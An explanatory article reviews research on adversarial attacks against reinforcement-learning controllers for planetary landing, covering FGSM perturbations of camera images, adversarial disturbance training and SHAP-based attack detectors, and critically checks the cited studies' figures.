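# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning controllers for planetary landing, and how to detect them

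## How a learned landing controller works and where it can be attacked

A planetary lander is a spacecraft that lands on the Moon, a planet or an asteroid. It uses its engines for the last stretch of the descent, and an onboard program continually sets how hard each one burns. For about a decade, research groups have tried replacing that program with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Training runs the network through a great many simulated landings and adjusts its internal weights based on the score for each one. The trained network, called the policy, turns each observation (the data that the sensors and navigation software deliver at one time step) into a thrust command.

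An attacker who knows what to change can alter a neural network's input very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and get a very different output. Such a change, chosen to make the policy act badly, is called an adversarial perturbation. The kind of attack that makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph may make a lander crash. Researchers are therefore interested in detectors, which are separate programs that report at each time step whether the policy is under attack. Few studies cover landing itself, and most experiments with attacks on learned controllers use video games or simulated robots.

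### The descent

Powered descent is the phase in which engines slow the lander, after any braking by the atmosphere and a parachute. On Mars, this phase starts late. Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing* that the radar altimeters are effectively unusable until the heat shield falls away. The software then has to work out the lander's position from an initial estimate that can be kilometres off and land it softly, typically within one minute.

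A lander's guidance, navigation and control (GNC) system repeats four steps until touchdown. First, sensors measure the range to the ground by radar or laser, take camera images, and record accelerations and turning rates with an inertial measurement unit. A navigation filter then combines these readings into an estimate of the lander's state, meaning its position, velocity and attitude (which way it points). Typically, the filter predicts what each sensor should read, given the last estimate and the thrust since then, and corrects the estimate by some share of the difference. Engineers call that difference the residual. Guidance uses the estimate to compute a path to the target, or at least the acceleration needed now. Control converts that path or acceleration into thrust levels for the individual engines.

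Signal delay prevents operators on Earth from correcting a lander in its final minute. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, depending on the planets' orbital positions, so the lander will have landed or crashed before the first sign of trouble arrives. A signal from the Moon takes only about 1.3 seconds, but the policy that Gaudet and colleagues trained gets a new state estimate every 0.2 seconds. With a 2.6-second round trip, an operator's correction would arrive about thirteen decisions after the state it was based on. The delay also hampers an attacker on the ground. A perturbation computed for a particular camera frame cannot reach the spacecraft in time, so the attacker has to prepare it beforehand or already have code running on board.

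### What steers landers today

Planetary landers still mostly use guidance and control methods that don't involve neural networks. Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, write that classical guidance and model-based optimal control dominate because they are interpretable and reliable. Apollo's computers were too weak for optimal control, so mission designers used polynomial trajectories instead (Nehma, Quinn and colleagues, 2026, *DreamLander*). Mars Science Laboratory, the mission that delivered the Curiosity rover in 2012, computed a multi-phase trajectory at the start of powered descent and used six feedback loops to follow it. Its expected landing ellipse measured 19 km by 7 km. Gaudet and colleagues attribute the size of the ellipse partly to the radar, which measured altitude and velocity but not position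 over the ground, and partly to a guidance law that could manage only small diversions.

Convex optimisation is the main modern alternative to a learned controller. A fuel-saving landing is hard to compute because a running engine cannot throttle below some minimum thrust. This leaves a hole in the middle of the set of permitted thrusts, so general-purpose solvers are not guaranteed to find the best trajectory. "Lossless convexification" replaces this set with a larger one that has no hole, constructed so that the best solution to the easier problem is also the best solution to the original. A solver can then finish in a bounded time, as an onboard computer requires. Gaudet and colleagues list the method's limitations. The basic version treats the lander as a point mass and leaves a separate controller to aim the engines. It also keeps the lander inside a cone above the target, which does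 not work for a landing on the floor of a deep crater.

Terrain-relative navigation supplies the missing position fix by matching camera images against a stored map. NASA's Perseverance rover used it to land in 2021. Learned components have started to appear in this step. *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) describes a network that picks out craters in images taken from lunar orbit, and a Kalman filter (a standard navigation filter) that turns the matches into a position. In simulation, the position error shrank from kilometres to under 100 metres. Such a network issues no thrust commands, but a perturbed image could presumably mislead it too. NASA is still testing its own precision-landing equipment on Earth. NASA's *Practicing for Safe Landings on the Moon and Beyond* (2026) shows a drone carrying the agency's Safe and Precise Landing system in August 2026.

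Leiva-Vélez and colleagues treat learned policies as academic work and name none that has flown a landing. Their paper is short and preliminary and doesn't survey all missions, so this is only weak evidence that none has, but the learned landers discussed below also all flew only in simulation. Learned control has been used in orbit, on the free-flying robots described in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025), but those robots don't land. Wang and Aouf (2024), in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, say that vulnerability to adversarial attack is what keeps learned landing in simulation. That seems too strong, since the lack of formal guarantees and the conservatism of mission planners would probably be enough by themselves.

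### Training a policy

Training runs in episodes. In each one, the simulator puts the lander at a random starting point and passes the policy an observation. The policy returns an action, here a thrust command. The simulator then moves the lander and returns the next observation and a number called the reward. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Later rewards count a little less than earlier ones (Wang and Aouf multiply by 0.99 for each step).

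The designer has to write a reward that accurately describes a good landing. Wang and Aouf, whose Mars lander steers by camera, give 40 points for a touchdown within 5 metres of the target at less than 2 m/s. They subtract 100 if a fifth or more of the camera image goes black, since this means the lander has drifted off the edge of the terrain model. At every step they also subtract points in proportion to the difference between the lander's velocity and a reference velocity. Without this feedback at each step, the policy would have to make a soft landing by chance before it could learn from one.

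A lander never has direct access to its true state, and reinforcement-learning researchers call this condition partial observability. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues write it as

o = h(x) + η

where x is the true state, h describes what the sensors can pick up of it, η is sensor noise, and o is the observation. A single photograph, for example, shows where the lander is but not how fast it is moving. Designers get round this by giving the policy several successive observations at once, or a network with some memory.

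Two training methods recur in the landing work. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used by Gaudet and colleagues and by Leiva-Vélez and colleagues, runs the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and then collects new runs with the updated policy. It limits how far a single update can shift those likelihoods, so that one bad batch of runs does not ruin a policy that already flies well. Soft actor-critic (SAC), used by Wang and Aouf, stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, using additional networks that estimate how much reward an action will bring. It also rewards some randomness in the policy, which keeps the lander trying different actions early in training.

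Gaudet and colleagues concede that nothing in this procedure guarantees stability. They argue that the guarantees of rival methods hold only if the mathematical model matches the real vehicle, whereas a policy can be trained and tested in a simulator as detailed as engineers choose to build. That is a reasonable reply to concerns about ordinary engineering uncertainty, but a weaker one to concerns about an attacker, because a policy that copes with thousands of random cases may still fail on one that an attacker searched for. The deployed policy is also a fixed target, since engineers normally switch exploration off and leave the weights unchanged.

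### Numbers or pictures

Learned landers take different inputs, which greatly affects how one would attack them. The policy of Gaudet and colleagues controls a simulated 2,000 kg Mars lander. It receives the navigation system's estimate of the state and directly sets the thrust of four engines, each between 1,000 and 5,000 newtons. Each decision takes less than a millisecond.

*DreamLander* describes a recent, related controller whose policy receives 14 numbers, including attitude, distance from the target and velocity. Some of these come from simulated laser-ranging and inertial sensors. Starting about 140 metres above a simulated Moon, the policy has to land within 2 metres of the target at no more than 0.3 m/s. Nehma and colleagues count 92 successes in 100 attempts, though they then give the rate as 98%. When they moved the target about 11 metres to one side, the count fell to 81. They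 attribute the extra failures to the policy's learned tendency to drop close to the ground and then slide sideways towards the target, which causes failures on uneven terrain. All of these failures happened without an attacker, and a crash rate under attack is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

Other groups add a camera. According to Wang and Aouf, Scorsoglio and colleagues combined onboard images with altimeter data for a lunar landing. The same paper reports that Ciabatti and colleagues combined colour images, a cloud of laser range points and the lander's relative position and attitude, training the policy first on a simulated Moon and then transferring it to other bodies. Wang and Aouf's own controller uses only a camera. It takes two successive colour images of 24 by 24 pixels as input and uses three policies during the descent, one above 400 metres, one from 400 to 30 metres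 and one below 30 metres. It landed in all 300 unattacked test descents.

Two such images hold 3,456 numbers, compared with *DreamLander*'s 14. An attacker who can change every pixel imperceptibly has far more options than one who must falsify an altitude, and the navigation filter may reject an altitude that disagrees with the predicted motion. The mixed designs fall somewhere between, since a false image leaves the altimeter reading intact. Wang and Aouf chose the camera-only design to save power and computation, but it leaves the policy with nothing to check the camera against.

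### Where an attacker can act

Surveys of the wider field sort attacks by the part of the system they touch. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used four headings: state, action, model and reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as targets, and find that most published attacks go for what the agent perceives. For a lander it helps to set the equation of motion from Leiva-Vélez and colleagues beside the observation equation above. In slightly simplified notation,

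acceleration = g + (T + e)/m + d

where g is gravity, T the commanded thrust, e the error in delivering it, m the mass and d any outside disturbance.

An attack on observations changes o. The attacker needs access to the path between sensor and policy, or a way to alter the scene in front of the camera. A single false frame will seldom crash a lander, because the policy can correct itself when the next true frame arrives. Wu and colleagues note that the harm in reinforcement learning may take several steps to build up.

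An attack on commanded actions changes the action T after the policy has chosen it, so a detector that examines only the camera images would miss it. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by Lee and colleagues that spreads a limited budget of action changes over the moments when they do the most damage. Lee and colleagues tested it partly on a popular lunar-lander game, which is a poor guide to real landings. Gaudet and colleagues object that the game's starting points vary sideways by only three times the width of the landing site.

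Disturbance attacks act on the physical environment or the engines, through d and e. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues train a second network to make the lander miss its target by applying an outside force, misaligning the thrust and reducing engine efficiency, all within fixed bounds. The second network makes more sense as a search for the worst weather and hardware faults within those bounds than as a model of a real attacker, because it is hard to picture anyone pushing a lander off course above Mars.

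The remaining attacks happen before launch, during training. Someone with access can corrupt the training data (for a lander, the simulator, its terrain and its starting conditions), tamper with the reward, or edit the finished weights. One such attack, the backdoor, lets the policy behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. Training can also continue after launch. Gaudet and colleagues suggest that landers send telemetry home to improve the simulator and update the policy, in which case falsified telemetry would affect the next version.

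The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the point of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute which way to change each pixel. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this in a single step. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at most observe the policy's inputs and outputs. Wu and colleagues also use "grey-box" for partial knowledge. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. Wu and colleagues summarise work in which Behzadan and colleagues trained an imitation of a policy for balancing a pole on a cart, built perturbations against the imitation, and found that many also fooled the original. Fan and colleagues found that perturbations made for one Atari policy also worked on policies trained with different algorithms. Neither result concerns landing. A lander that descends once, far from Earth, gives an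 outsider little behaviour to imitate, but its simulator and ground tests would provide much more.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector can fail by missing an attack or by raising an alarm when there is none. The second failure is not harmless. If an alarm hands the lander to a fallback controller, a simpler and verified program kept in reserve, then a false one forces that handover in the middle of a burn. Suppose a detector watches 1,000 time steps, of which 100 are under attack (the counts are invented):

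| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked steps | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unattacked steps | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of attacked steps that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of unattacked steps that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all steps that it gets right, (90 + 855) out of 1,000, or 94.5%.

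When attacks are rare, accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. If 10% of inputs are attacked, a program that never raises an alarm is 90% accurate. Wang and Aouf report an average accuracy of 96.35% for their landing detector, defining accuracy as correct verdicts divided by all inputs. In their conclusion, they call the same figure a "detection rate". They don't give a false alarm rate, and readers can't calculate one from the accuracy alone.

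Detection and false alarm rates also depend on whether a study counts time steps or whole descents. A one-minute descent with a decision every 0.2 seconds has 300 time steps, so a false alarm rate of 5% per step means about 15 false alarms in a descent without an attack. Some studies count whole descents and may treat a descent as flagged after a single alarm, which raises both rates.

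## Simulated attacks on the landing camera and on the descent

Wang and Aouf attacked the camera images of their simulated Mars lander, and Leiva-Vélez and colleagues attacked the motion of a simulated lunar lander. Both attacks use small errors that all push the same way, so the errors add up instead of mostly cancelling, as errors in random directions would.

### The Fast Gradient Sign Method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a quick way to fool image classifiers. The method starts from the loss, a number that measures how far a network's output is from the correct one. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. FGSM keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image:

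x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, θ the network's weights, y the correct output and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount, ε. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in this formula and most image files store it in 256 levels, so an ε of 5/255 changes each value by five grey levels. A white-box attacker needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute x′.

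The effect is easy to calculate for a linear controller. Suppose the controller sets sideways thrust, from −1 (full thrust to the left) to 1 (full thrust to the right), as a weighted sum of the 1,728 values in a small colour image (24 × 24 pixels, three colours each). Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε = 5/255, or about 0.0196, raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights by that amount. Each change shifts the output to the right by 0.01 × 0.0196 = 0.000196, so the total shift is 1,728 × 0.000196, or about 0.34, which is about a sixth of the full thrust range.

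If the same pixel values change by the same amount but in random directions, most of the shifts cancel, typically leaving about √1,728 × 0.000196, or 0.008. The chosen change is therefore about 42 times as effective, although both changes would look equally faint to a person.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, a change chosen by the attacker shifts the output by εmn. The shift from a random change grows only with the square root of n, so the attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. With two images instead of one, the output of the controller above would shift by 0.68 under attack and by about 0.012 under random noise. With only 14 inputs, as in the *DreamLander* controller, an attack would shift the output less than four times as much as random noise.

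For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That ε is large, but the digits stay readable because they are almost pure black and white. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train.

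The tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict that explanation. The networks were markedly non-linear even within a small perturbation, and more so along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM still works on such networks. The linear example can illustrate how a thousand invisible changes might move a thrust command, but it can't reliably predict how far a particular policy's command will move.

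### The simulated Mars lander

Wang and Aouf took their landing site from a terrain model of Jezero Crater, based on images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars. The site measures about 14 km by 7 km. Blender, a 3D graphics program, renders the view from a downward-pointing camera on the lander. From 1,200 metres up, the camera covers a square roughly 1,230 metres wide in an image 24 pixels wide, so each pixel spans about 51 metres of ground. From 30 metres up, a pixel spans about 1.3 metres. A successful landing must end within 5 metres of the target, so from high up the policy can only steer by large features of the terrain.

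The simulator treats the lander as a point mass. At each time step it adds the thrust to the aerodynamic drag, divides by the current mass to get the acceleration, and updates the velocity and then the position. Air density and wind come from the Mars Climate Database, and the mass falls as the engines burn fuel. The printed force equation omits gravity, presumably because of an oversight in the write-up, not in the simulator.

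The simulator treats the lander as a point mass, which has no attitude, so the engines can push it sideways without tilting it. A real lander often has to tilt to move sideways, which also swings a camera fixed to its body. Wang and Aouf's policy therefore does not need to distinguish tilt from drift in the images, and an attacker cannot make the simulated lander tumble. This simplification could make the attack look easier or harder than it would be on a real lander.

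The policy processes each of the two camera images with three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Further layers reduce the results to 16 numbers, and the rest of the network uses these to compute thrust along three axes. Wang and Aouf's detector also uses those 16 numbers.

Wang and Aouf divided the descent among three policies because the terrain texture blurs close to the ground, and they chose the handover altitudes, 400 and 30 metres, by looking at the rendered images. They trained the policies in order, starting each later one from the positions and velocities the lander had at the end of the previous one. An attack at high altitude might therefore cause harm by bringing the lander to the handover in a state that the next policy was not trained on. Wang and Aouf did not test for this separately.

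All 300 simulated landings without an attack succeeded, which is a solid baseline for the simulator. If the true failure rate were much above 1%, at least one landing would very probably have failed.

### Landings under attack

In the attacked descents, a program between the simulator and the policy applied FGSM to the images, starting at a random time step. The program used the policy's weights to compute a new perturbation for every frame. On a real mission, only code already running on the spacecraft could do this.

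Wang and Aouf flew 30 descents at each of five perturbation sizes. They judged success by the limits used in training, 5 metres and 2 m/s. The last column below adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from their counts with Wilson's method:

| Perturbation size (ε) | Successful landings | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 of 300 | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1/255 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 89–100% |
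| 5/255 | 12 of 30 | 40% | 25–58% |
| 10/255 | 6 of 30 | 20% | 10–37% |
| 15/255 | 1 of 30 | 3.33% | 1–17% |
| 20/255 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0–11% |

The fall from 30 successes to 12 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The difference between 12 and 6 is less certain because the intervals overlap widely. The damage begins somewhere between one and five grey levels, a range that Wang and Aouf did not test. One grey level is the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold, so it is the weakest possible test of the policy with such images. Wang and Aouf attribute the success at one grey level (1/255) to the layers that extract features from the images. Feedback could explain it equally well, since a lander that drifts slightly off course can correct at the next time step.

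The published table also gives an average success rate of 48.67%, but its rows add up to 49 successful landings in 150 descents, or 32.67%. An average of 48.67% would require 73. A misprint in a single row is unlikely to explain the difference. To supply the missing 24 landings, the success rate would have to be 100% at 10/255, about 83% at 15/255, or 80% at 20/255, and any of these would mean that a stronger attack did less harm than a weaker one. The table's average for detection accuracy does match its rows, so the error is probably in the printed 48.67%. Even a correct average would mean little, since it depends on which five perturbation sizes the experimenters chose.

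How long each attack lasted is less clear. Wang and Aouf write that the perturbation continued for 30 time steps or until touchdown. The European Space Agency (ESA) funded the work, and its project summary, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), describes two separate experiments. In one, the attack ran from a random moment until touchdown. In the other, it began within the first 130 time steps and lasted for 30.

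The difference affects how to interpret the failures. If the attack ran to touchdown, the policy never received another true image, so it had no chance to recover. If the attack stopped after 30 steps, the policy often failed even with true images for the rest of the descent, which would be more worrying. The table probably describes attacks that ran to touchdown, because ESA discusses landing success with that experiment and the detector's average accuracy there, 96.06%, is close to the 96.35% in the journal paper. Its average accuracy with the 30-step attack was 90.16%.

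A failed landing in this table can also be anything from a gentle touchdown 6 metres from the target, which might not harm a mission at all, to an impact at 50 m/s, which would end it. Wang and Aouf do not break the failures down. The distribution of touchdown speeds and distances from the target would be more useful for a mission than the success rate.

The biggest gap in the experiment is that Wang and Aouf never tested their policy on images with random changes of five or ten grey levels. Their results support their conclusion that the policy lacks robustness to adversarial attacks. But if it also failed on random changes, the failures would have little to do with the attacker's careful choice of changes. The policy would be fragile in general, and might also fail with a dusty lens or a noisy camera. The linear example suggests that random changes would do far less harm, but a test would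 settle the question and should be easy to run in the same simulator.

An engineer also cannot take a safe ε from one study and apply it to another system. The same ESA project applied FGSM to a network that estimates another spacecraft's position and attitude from photographs during a rendezvous. ESA reports that the network's attitude error stayed fairly steady for values of ε up to 0.1, about 25 grey levels, and rose sharply above 0.3. Wang and Aouf's lander, however, failed every time at 20 grey levels. The comparison is loose, because the rendezvous network does not steer anything and was not trained by reinforcement learning.

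### Stronger attacks on other controllers

FGSM is also one of the weaker white-box attacks. It takes a single step, so it can miss a better perturbation that a multi-step search would find. It treats each frame separately and changes every pixel value by the same amount, whether or not that pixel matters. Wang and Aouf's attacker also started at a random time, while a real attacker would presumably choose the most damaging moment.

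An attacker targeting a policy must also decide what to use for y in the formula. A classifier's images come with correct labels, but no one can say what the correct thrust is for a given picture of Mars. If the attacker uses the policy's own normal command with a squared-error loss, the gradient FGSM relies on is zero, because the unaltered image already reproduces that command exactly and the loss is at its minimum. Wang and Aouf call y the target output but don't specify which target or loss they used. A different choice might have made the attack on the same lander noticeably stronger or weaker.

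Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise a related objection to attacks borrowed from image classification. These attacks try to change the next action as much as possible, but a controller can often make up for one bad action with the next, so even a large change may not reduce its total reward much. The paper's own attack, STAR, uses reinforcement learning to train a second network that decides which inputs to perturb, and by how much, to lower the controller's total reward.

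The tests of STAR used simulated four-legged robots, whose policies receive 34 numbers such as joint angles and body speed. On one robot, random noise lowered the average reward by 1.5%, FGSM by 13.0% and STAR by 33.9%, all under the same limit on perturbation size. Attacks that take repeated, smaller gradient steps, a standard refinement of FGSM, mostly lowered the reward by more than FGSM but less than STAR. The robot still walked under the strongest attack, at about 3.3 metres per second instead of 3.8.

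These experiments did not involve a lander, and a perturbation of joint angles cannot be converted into grey levels, but the ranking of the attacks is still informative. FGSM did several times as much harm as random noise, and a planned attack did well over twice as much as FGSM. Wang and Aouf's success rates therefore describe only one fairly simple attack. A better attack might succeed every time at 5/255, or succeed at 1/255, where FGSM never did.

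### Attacks on the lander's motion

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks on observations from attacks on dynamics, meaning the way the vehicle moves. A false image does harm only if the policy responds with a different command, whereas a push moves the lander regardless of the policy's command.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues studied attacks on dynamics for a point-mass lander above the Moon. Their simulator combines the equation of motion given earlier with one for the mass:

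rate of change of mass = −|T| / (I · g₀)

Here T is the commanded thrust, I is the specific impulse (a measure of how much thrust an engine gets from its propellant) and g₀ is standard gravity on Earth. If the specific impulse drops, the lander burns more propellant for the same thrust and loses mass faster than planned.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues describe the contest between the lander and the adversary (the network that sets the outside force, the thrust misalignment and the loss of specific impulse) as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. In the notation that Schott and colleagues use for robust control, the designer looks for

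min over π of max over δ of J(π, δ)

where π is the policy, δ a permitted disturbance and J the expected cost. In words, the designer wants the policy whose worst case is least bad.

The actual training departs from this ideal because the lander's and adversary's rewards do not cancel out. The lander earns reward at every step for moving along a reference path at a suitable speed, and loses some for using thrust. The adversary's reward is the distance between the lander's final position and the landing pad, so it gains nothing by making the lander hit the pad too hard. Its search will therefore find disturbances that cause misses but could overlook others that cause hard impacts.

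The adversary can also raise or lower the disturbance by only a limited amount at each step, so a sideways force builds up gradually, as a real one usually would. The total disturbance stays within the bounds that Leiva-Vélez and colleagues used for random disturbances.

A steady disturbance can push a lander much further off course than a random one of equal size. In an example with invented numbers, an unwanted sideways acceleration of 0.1 m/s² acts on a lander for 60 seconds and the controller does not correct it. If the direction never changes, the lander ends up 180 metres off course and moving sideways at 6 m/s. If the direction flips at random every 0.2 seconds, the lander typically ends up about 12 metres off course and moving sideways at about 0.35 m/s. The small errors add up over time, just as they add up across an image in the pixel example.

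Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained the lander in three stages, all with PPO. They first taught it to land from random starting points without disturbances. They then added random disturbances of increasing strength, a common way of making policies robust. Finally, they trained the adversary and the lander against each other, alternating between the two. For the evaluation, they varied the force, the thrust misalignment and the efficiency loss, separately and together. They ran 100 simulated descents for each setting, including some settings that exceeded anything in training.

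The adversary significantly degraded the policy trained on random disturbances, while staying within the same bounds. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues conclude that tests with random disturbances may overestimate how robust a lander is. That conclusion is convincing, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the adversary's disturbances were both smooth over time and chosen to do harm. A comparison with smooth disturbances that weren't chosen to do harm, such as a slowly wandering crosswind, would show how much of the damage comes from smoothness alone. If most of the damage does, engineers could get much of the benefit by randomising their simulations more realistically, without training an adversary.

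The lander in this study directly observes the current outside acceleration, the thrust misalignment and the efficiency loss. A real lander would have to estimate these from its motion, with some delay and error. The adversary still did damage despite this advantage, and a policy without it might well do worse.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call their study preliminary. They report their results in plots and words, without stating success rates or landing errors in metres, so readers cannot compare them with Wang and Aouf's figures. The study also tests robustness and does not model a hostile intruder. Schott and colleagues point out that a model's owner may use adversarial attacks to look for its weaknesses, which is the natural use of the attacks in this study.

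### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means attacking a network while it trains, so that it learns to withstand the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a handwritten-digit classifier's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size barely helped, giving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The adversarially trained network's wrong answers still had a high average confidence of 81.4%.

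The lunar experiments show a similar pattern. The policy trained without disturbances performed worse as soon as any appeared. Training on random disturbances helped under most conditions. Training against the adversary gave the best results at high disturbance levels, but that policy lost some landing precision when the disturbances were mild. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues think it had partly specialised in the disturbances the adversary produced, and they propose mixing adversarial, random and undisturbed descents throughout training. The lost precision matters for an actual mission because most landings would presumably take place under mild conditions, and protection against rare, severe disturbances may not justify making those landings slightly less precise.

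Wang and Aouf did not retrain their policies on attacked images. They suggest training against attacks on the dynamics as a next step, which Leiva-Vélez and colleagues have since done. Such training probably would not protect a camera-guided lander from attacks on its images. A policy can learn to correct for a push because its next observation shows where the push has taken it, but an attacker who controls the images can falsify that observation.

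## Detecting attacks from the controller's own explanations

A perturbation of a few grey levels is hard to spot in an image, but it can only change the thrust command by changing something inside the policy. Wang and Aouf's detector therefore monitors how much each of the policy's internal features contributes to the command, instead of examining the camera image. It measures these contributions with SHAP values, which researchers developed to explain a network's output to people. Aouf's group first used SHAP values to detect attacks on a learned controller in a study of drones.

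### Attacks on a simulated drone

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) describes a policy trained to fly a simulated quadcopter past obstacles to a goal about 20 metres away. The policy receives five successive depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance, and the distance and bearing to the goal. It sets the forward speed and turning rate. The attacker altered only the depth images, using the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which applies FGSM repeatedly. The chosen attack used 20 steps of one grey level each. The printed formula doesn't cap the total change, so a pixel could apparently change by up to 20 grey levels.

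Attacking a single frame did little harm because the drone recovered afterwards. When the attack covered five consecutive frames, starting at a random moment, the drone completed the course in only 35% of runs. Hickling and colleagues compare this with 97% without an attack, but the 97% comes from runs with a safety aid that steers the drone away from nearby obstacles. They switched this aid off for the attacked runs. With neither the aid nor an attack, the drone completed the course in 80% of runs. The fair comparison is therefore 80% against 35%, which matches the 56% reduction given in their conclusion.

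### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to machine-learning models under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). In SHAP, the players are the model's input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output.

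Suppose a policy sets its sideways thrust from two internal features. Feature A responds to a crater rim on the left of the image, and feature B responds to the ground drifting between frames. With invented numbers, the average command might depend on which features are known as follows:

| Known features | Average sideways thrust |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 N |
| A only | 300 N |
| B only | 200 N |
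| A and B | 600 N |

A's contribution depends on the order in which the features become known. If A comes first, it raises the command from 100 to 300 N, a contribution of 200 N. If A comes after B, it raises the command from 200 to 600 N, a contribution of 400 N. A's Shapley value is the average of the two, 300 N. B contributes 100 N when it comes first and 300 N when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 200 N. The two Shapley values add up to 500 N, the difference between the actual command of 600 N and the average of 100 N.

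With n features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the average output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both fractions equal one half.

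Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP values are the only way of dividing credit among features that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature must not lose credit when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. These are good reasons to trust SHAP values as a fair division of credit, but only experiments can show whether an attack will produce recognisable SHAP values.

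### DeepSHAP and its background samples

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Sixteen features form 65,536 sets, and the 3,456 pixel values of two small camera images form more than 10^1,000. A network also can't run with an input missing, so the program fills the gap with values from background samples, which are ordinary observations recorded beforehand, and averages the output over those samples. With 16 features and 1,000 background samples, the exact method would need about 65 million runs through the later part of the policy at every time step.

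DeepSHAP is a much faster approximation. It compares the current input with the background and works backwards through the network, dividing the change in each unit's output by the change in its input. For example, a unit might pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If its input was −1 in the background and is 3 now, its input has risen by 4 and its output by 3, so the ratio is 0.75. DeepSHAP multiplies these ratios along each path from a feature to the command, adds up the paths, and multiplies the total by the change in the feature.

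This shortcut assumes that the features are independent and the network is linear. Neither is true of a landing policy, so the results can differ from the exact Shapley values. That matters less for detecting attacks than for explaining why the lander turned left, because detection only requires that the values differ consistently between clean and attacked inputs.

Hickling and colleagues checked their approximation by adding up the SHAP values over one drone flight. The total followed the actual turning command closely, apart from a constant offset. They interpreted this offset as a slight built-in tendency to turn one way. It corresponds to the 100 N in the example above.

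### Making the drone detector fast enough

The idea of using SHAP values to detect attacks came from image classification. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, calculated SHAP values for the second-to-last layer of a classifier and trained a separate network to recognise attacked images from them. They suspected that perturbations work mainly through fragile features and leave sturdier ones, such as the wheels of a car, largely intact. In one example, the SHAP values for a picture of a car altered to be classified as a cat showed a mixture of the patterns typical of cars and cats.

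Fidel and colleagues' detector reached an AUC of about 97%, meaning that it would score a random attacked image above a random clean one about 97% of the time. It also did well on types of attack it had not been trained on. However, Hickling and colleagues note that its detection rate varied by attack and dataset from 12.6% to 100%, with most rates above 90%.

A drone's turning rate has no classes like "car" and "cat" whose patterns could mix, so it was not obvious that the method would carry over. Hickling and colleagues tried three kinds of detector:

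| Detector | Accuracy | Time to compute SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fully connected network | 56% | 13.14 s |
| Convolutional network on SHAP images | 80% | 13.33 s |
| LSTM over ten time steps | 91% | 0.019 s |

The convolutional detector takes a SHAP value for every pixel of the five depth images, 163,840 in all, and processes them as images. It needs 13 seconds, which is too slow to use in flight because the policy chooses an action in about 0.056 seconds. The LSTM detector uses a long short-term memory network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. Its input is only 48 SHAP values per time step, calculated at the smallest internal layer that depends on the images alone, and it adds only about 0.02 seconds.

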